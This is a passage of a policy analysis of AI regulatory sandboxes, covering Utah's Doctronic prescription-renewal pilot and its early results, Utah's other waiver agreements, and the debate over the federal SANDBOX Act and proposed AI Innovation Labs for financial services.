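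Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still applied, and patients could still sue. Federal law also applied, because a state cannot waive it. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law, too, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depended on the agency not intervening as well as on Utah's waiver.

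Under the plan, doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. They would check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then review 5 to 10 percent each month. These numbers are reasonable for catching common mistakes but small for catching rare ones. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

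Doctronic had to report how often its AI approved renewals, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learned of. Later phases would add customer satisfaction and speed. But the agreement set no pass mark for any of these measures. The plan also had no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, which is unfortunate because the AI should be judged against ordinary practice. If, as Doctronic's proposal says, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might well be an improvement.

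### What the trial has found so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarised the results for the first five months, which came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had judged 97 percent of the recommended renewals appropriate. The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31 percent of these referrals were "overly cautious".

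The results are encouraging, but 97 percent is a generous score. The second doctor seems to have reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the extra review could only raise the score. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, doctors must agree with that system more than 98 percent of the time before it can leave the first phase. Doctronic's 97 percent would fall short of that standard if Utah counted agreement the same way for both companies.

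A bigger limitation is that Doctronic was still in the first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, seven months in. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the old rule still applied in practice. The data show how well the AI's recommendations match doctors' opinions, but not yet what happens when no doctor checks first, which the waiver was supposed to test.

About three months after launch, the office reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but acknowledged that it lacked "robust evidence on benefits". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect less data at first and add economic and public health outcomes later. Starting with safety makes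 sense, but the trial might end before anyone learns whether patients miss fewer doses. Its first term was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that every refill calls for clinical judgement, since a patient who renews without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported the board. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every refill.

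The state had a good answer on safety for the first phase, but the medical board had the better argument on learning. Doctronic had promised in its proposal that the board would "learn from the experience" and see the results, yet the state launched the trial without telling the board, which advises it on medical licensing. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, called the safeguards meaningful but, as TechRepublic reported, also pointed to limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions of accountability. Doctronic's proposal had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 percent of the time. The study didn't test renewals, and Doctronic's founders were among its authors.

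Utah has since tightened the trial. Originally Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 cases in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals, so a good record with cholesterol pills can't make up for a lack of evidence about antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. Regulators are clearly learning how to run such a trial, but so far they have used the lessons to change Doctronic's contract and not the law.

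### Has any law changed?

Utah has signed at least seven agreements. The first two were with ElizaChat, the mental wellness app, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office's FAQ lists five more. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, Nolla Health treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy exercises. All seven involve health, although the programme is open to any regulated field. Texas had no publicly known participants as of July 2026.

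HB 452, a 2025 act on mental health chatbots, is the best candidate for a law that came out of Utah's programme. The act restricts what companies may do with users' personal information and requires a chatbot to disclose that it is one. It also gives some legal protection to developers who follow good practice. Deseret News credits this law and two others to the office's process of running pilots and then proposing regulations.

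Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, and Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, give a slightly different account. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025), they trace HB 452 to a report that the office wrote after consulting hundreds of people. They had good reason to credit the waivers if the waivers had helped shape the bill. The timing also suggests that the bill came from consultation. The office opened in May 2024 and the legislature passed the bill in early 2025, too soon for a trial with ElizaChat to have produced much data.

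HB 452 is therefore a good argument for having an AI office that studies problems and talks to people, but it supports Allen's point that regulators can do this without waivers. The other laws the office says it supported, on subjects such as deepfakes and moving data between social networks, don't appear to come from trials either. There is no clear case yet of Utah relaxing an AI rule for one firm, studying the results and then rewriting the rule for everyone. The programme is young, and the Doctronic trial could still become the first.

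### From one firm's waiver to a national model

The Foundation for American Innovation has a sensible suggestion for turning a trial into a general rule. It thinks agreements with single companies are fine for collecting early data but involve too much paperwork and risk of favouritism to last. As evidence comes in, it argues, the state should instead grant waivers to any company whose system meets performance benchmarks, such as accuracy in renewing prescriptions. The legislature could later write the same benchmarks into law.

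This would make lessons much less likely to stay inside one firm's contract, because the waiver would already be close to a general rule. The foundation admits that setting the standards would be difficult. Doctronic's results show why, since the same renewals score 91 or 97 percent depending on how many doctors' opinions are counted. Agreement with doctors may also be the wrong test if the AI sometimes detects things they miss. Legion Health's thresholds are a step toward such standards, but they apply to only one company.

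Utah's politicians want Congress to adopt the state's model. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a light national standard, but the plan was short of votes. On 2 April Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, hosted a meeting between the state's leaders and its members of Congress. He hoped that a federal version of Utah's office, which would give companies flexibility while recommending consumer protections, could break the deadlock. Chris Koopman of the Abundance Institute told Deseret News he hoped Utah's approach would appear in the final bill. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who criticised Trump's plan as too weak, also saw a federal sandbox as a possible compromise.

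Whether a federal sandbox taught regulators anything would depend on which parts of the model Congress copied. In Utah, the head of the agency that enforces a rule must sign any agreement to relax it, so the people best placed to fix the rule are involved from the start. Under Cruz's SANDBOX Act, the White House could overrule the agencies. Nabil argues that an annual report to Congress followed by a joint resolution is too slow and too political, and wants agencies to use the findings directly in their own rulemaking.

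Kennedy told Deseret News that the administration could "lift the template that already is working". By about that time, Utah's AI office had received two monthly reports from Doctronic.

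## How do supporters answer the charge that a sandbox is a loophole?

Opponents of the SANDBOX Act think it has little to do with learning. In Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, published the day Cruz introduced the bill, the group's J.B. Branch warned that companies with unsafe tools could get "hall passes from the very rules designed to protect the public". In a letter to congressional leaders that December, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) and more than 80 unions, consumer groups and environmental organisations called the bill "a moratorium by another name". The Center for American Progress argued in September 2026 that promoting innovation was only a "guise" for deregulation.

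In an opening statement on the day of the bill's launch, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz insisted that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI."

That last claim can't be quite right, because a firm wouldn't need a waiver for something that was already legal. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would block civil and criminal enforcement of the waived rule as long as the firm keeps to its agreement. But Cruz is right that all other laws would still apply. The coalition exaggerated in the opposite direction when it told Congress that the bill could arguably reach "any law or regulation", because a waiver could suspend rules and guidance but not a statute.

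### What consumers would keep

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, gives the fullest reply on consumer protection. Companies would remain liable to their customers, would have to report harm within 72 hours, and would lose the waiver's protection if they failed to comply.

Customers could still sue, but that helps least where only an agency can enforce a rule. Patients, for instance, can't sue to enforce the FDA's rules directly, so if the FDA didn't enforce them, patients would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence under state law. The company might then argue that it had federal permission to act as it did, and the bill doesn't specify how much weight courts should give that argument.

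The 72-hour deadline is strict because it starts when the incident happens, even if the company finds out later. But the bill defines economic damage so narrowly that a company wouldn't have to report most financial losses unless they came from an unfair or deceptive practice.

The reply is weakest on how to stop a trial that goes wrong. Loesel writes that failure to comply "immediately removes sandbox protections", but the director must give a company at least 30 days to fix a breach before revoking its waiver. Loesel is partly right, because the ban on enforcement holds only while the company complies, so an agency could apparently seek penalties during those 30 days. A bigger problem is that a company could keep to its terms and still hurt people. According to *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the bill expressly allows revocation only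 when a company breaks its terms. An agency could write a stopping point into the agreement, such as a maximum error rate, but the bill doesn't require one. Utah's AI office, by contrast, can remove a company at any time.

Loesel also compares the sandbox to a clinical trial for regulations. Patients in a clinical trial normally give their consent, but an AI company would only have to post a warning on a website, the coalition objects. The notice would contain more than the coalition implied, including that the company has no licence, if that is the case. But a patient or borrower could use the product without seeing the notice. A simple fix would be to show it to each customer before they use the product.

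The agency must draw up its own list of foreseeable risks, so the coalition is only partly right that applicants would drive the risk assessment. But the bill mentions only the private sector and technical experts as sources of outside views. Other people could comment on the general criteria for judging risks but would have no guaranteed say on a particular application.

### A worked example: explaining a refused loan

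A waiver could remove an important protection. Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, wants to relax the duty to explain refused loans. A lender with a waiver from that duty might not have to tell applicants why it turned them down.

Most of a lender's duty to notify applicants and explain rejections comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which a waiver couldn't set aside. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days and give a rejected applicant "specific reasons", either with the refusal or on request.

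The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau maintains Regulation B, which implements the Act and adds detail to it. Most importantly for AI, the regulation bars lenders from telling applicants only that they failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. It also comes with official commentary and sample forms. A waiver could suspend all of these additions.

The lender could then write "your score was too low" without facing a penalty under Regulation B. But the applicant could still argue in court that this isn't a specific reason, and regulators could still enforce the Act itself. The Act allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, on top of compensation. A cautious lender would probably keep explaining its refusals, in which case the waiver would achieve very little.

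The Chamber seems to understand this. Richards traces the duty to the Act and asks for an "explainability safe harbor", not a sandbox waiver. Lenders would rely on internal governance of their AI models "while still meeting ECOA's transparency requirements". It's hard to see how a lender could meet those requirements if it can't explain the model's decisions, and only Congress could excuse it from giving specific reasons.

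Critics have more reason to worry where Congress left the details to an agency. For example, the vehicle regulator wrote the safety standard that requires a foot-operated brake, so a waiver could remove that requirement completely.

### The White House and the agencies

Public Citizen objects that OSTP's director could override any agency that rejects an application, a power it calls unprecedented. Loesel defends the 90-day deadline for agencies as a way to prevent "bureaucratic gridlock" but doesn't defend the override.

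A deadline would have helped General Motors with its self-driving car because the problem there was delay, whereas an override applies when an agency has already refused. A supporter could reply that some agencies are so cautious that they would refuse almost everything. But then someone with expertise should hear the appeal, and Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, points out that OSTP is not a regulator and lacks the enforcement powers and specialist knowledge of a body like the FDA.

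The bill does leave agencies some leverage. The agency's head must sign the agreement that puts a waiver into effect, apparently even after an override, and it is unclear what would happen if the head refused. Courts could also be a check, and Steptoe sees plenty of room for applicants and their competitors to sue. But the bill's list of decisions that count as final for judicial review doesn't clearly include the director's approval of an appeal, or a waiver that takes effect because an agency missed its deadline, though a court might review them anyway.

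The Cato Institute supports a federal sandbox but shares some of these worries. It fears that a president could use almost unlimited waivers as a "fast pass around Congress". It also complains that the bill gives OSTP and the agencies a lot of work but no money. The lack of funding would strengthen the White House further, since an understaffed agency would miss more deadlines and each missed deadline could count as consent.

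Cato suggests allowing a veto over both approvals and denials but doesn't say who would hold it. Congress would be an awkward choice, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law.

Loesel emphasises that Congress would have the final say, since it could accept, change or reject each recommendation. That is true of permanent changes, but to propose a waiver for any firm to use, the director need only believe that it will advance AI in the United States. Firms could presumably renew this waiver for up to ten years without Congress ever voting on it, which for them would be almost as good as a repeal.

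### Is ten years still a trial?

In the opening statement, Cruz said the government could grant a waiver for two years but didn't mention that it could be renewed four times. The coalition called the ten-year maximum "far more time than could ever be necessary to pilot a project". Nabil, who favours sandboxes, largely agrees. Nabil cites Allen's research showing that most fintech sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years. For AI, Nabil would allow one to two years, plus or minus a few months depending on the product.

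A two-year waiver should usually be long enough to judge the rule, though there is a case for longer ones, since a company won't build a fleet of driverless trucks if it may have to park them in two years. When the waiver runs out, the rule should change for everyone if the trial has gone well, and the waiver should end if it has gone badly.

Under the bill, the director must normally renew a waiver whether or not anyone has learned anything from it. A safe product shouldn't have to shut down while an agency finishes revising a rule, but a short extension, available only once the agency has begun the revision, would prevent that.

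### Regulatory privilege

The longer waivers last, the more it matters who gets them, because a firm gains an advantage, called regulatory privilege, when the government excuses it from a rule that still binds its competitors. Nabil refers readers to *The Sandbox Paradox*, a 2020 law review article by Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell about balancing the need to help innovators against the risk of privilege.

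The balance is difficult because relief has to be valuable enough for firms to apply, but the more valuable it is, the more it disadvantages rivals without it. If two haulage companies have the same driverless truck but only one has a waiver from the rule about putting out warning devices, that company can run its trucks with no one on board and undercut the other, even though its technology is no better.

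People on the left and right both worry about this. Goodwin, a progressive, writes in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the bill uses deregulation as a way of "dispensing political favors". Cato warns that presidents could give favoured firms a decade of special treatment, and that the advantage could grow so large that other firms would have no real choice about joining the sandbox.

Loesel replies that small companies would gain most, although nothing in the bill reserves waivers for them. A better reply is that the bill doesn't limit how many firms can have a waiver, so a competitor could ask for the same relief. The director could also apply for waivers, and these would be open to anyone who met the conditions. That power is one of those that most concentrate control in the White House, but it is also the bill's best protection against favouritism. Still, the bill doesn't explicitly require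 officials to treat similar applicants alike, and the first firm to get a waiver could have months to win customers before anyone else got one.

Nabil would address privilege more directly. Officials would publish their eligibility rules and selection criteria, and would favour projects likely to reveal unclear or outdated rules. They would waive a rule only if it seriously impeded the test. Regular evaluations would check that the findings led to reforms for all similar firms. Nabil would also rewrite the bill's statement of purpose, which mentions AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation but not learning. Officials charged with creating jobs have little reason to end a waiver that creates them.

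Nabil's other big change would replace the single White House programme with several, each run by its sector's regulators. The FDA could handle medical devices, while finance would need several agencies to work together. Cato likes that the bill covers every agency, but this is compatible with Nabil's idea, since every agency could have its own sandbox. One of Cato's own examples supports Nabil, because the FDA ran the emergency authorisation of Covid vaccines, which Cato says was arguably a sandbox.

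Neither think tank wants Congress to drop the idea. In a letter to Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, Nabil (2025) commended Cruz for introducing the bill. But in his brief, Nabil warns that a future administration may well close a sandbox that lacks support from both parties. If so, firms would be unwise to count on ten years of relief.

### The fight over AI Innovation Labs

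In 2026 a sandbox proposal for finance got further in the Senate than Cruz's bill, and it resembled the sector-run model that Nabil prefers. It began with the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025 to let firms experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions".

Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, describes how the House version would work. Seven financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, would each set up an AI Innovation Lab. A firm would describe its project, name the rules it wanted the regulator to waive or modify, and propose an "alternative compliance strategy". If the regulator approved, the firm could test the project without facing enforcement of those rules.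 A coalition of 64 groups opposed this version in December 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination* (2025).

A provision for the labs then appeared in the CLARITY Act, the cryptocurrency bill. The Senate Banking Committee's May 2026 text apparently had no such provision, but a later draft, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, listed one. It also listed a separate "micro-innovation sandbox" under the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild's commentary *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026), that sandbox explicitly covers AI but is "not a complete regulatory waiver", and firms in it would still have to follow the applicable securities and commodities laws.

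The Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained that the "AI Sandbox" would encourage firms to keep their profits and staff numbers low to stay in it. This seems to describe the micro-innovation sandbox rather than the labs, which are easy to confuse with it. The warning is still useful to anyone who hopes to prevent privilege by limiting waivers to small firms.

Opposition to the labs grew over the summer. In a letter of 31 July, included in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, warned of lending models that discriminate, abusive debt collection, and fraud-detection systems that wrongly freeze people's accounts. They also argued that financial firms don't need exemptions because they already use AI for underwriting, trading and customer service under existing law. This is a good point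 against the claim that regulation is keeping AI out of finance, but it doesn't show that every rule is worth keeping.

The labs would have met one of the main complaints about the SANDBOX Act by leaving decisions to financial regulators, but this made little difference to opponents. Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed both the letter against Cruz's bill and the letter against the labs, and the 78 groups saw "no need" for any carve-out that lets firms use AI in ways that would otherwise break federal law. Many consumer groups oppose waivers altogether, so the better-designed waivers that Cato and Nabil want may win over fewer opponents than the think tanks hope.

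The CLARITY Act failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026 by a vote of 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. Every Democrat and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The labs were at most a small part of a long bill about cryptocurrency, so the result is poor evidence of how senators feel about AI sandboxes.
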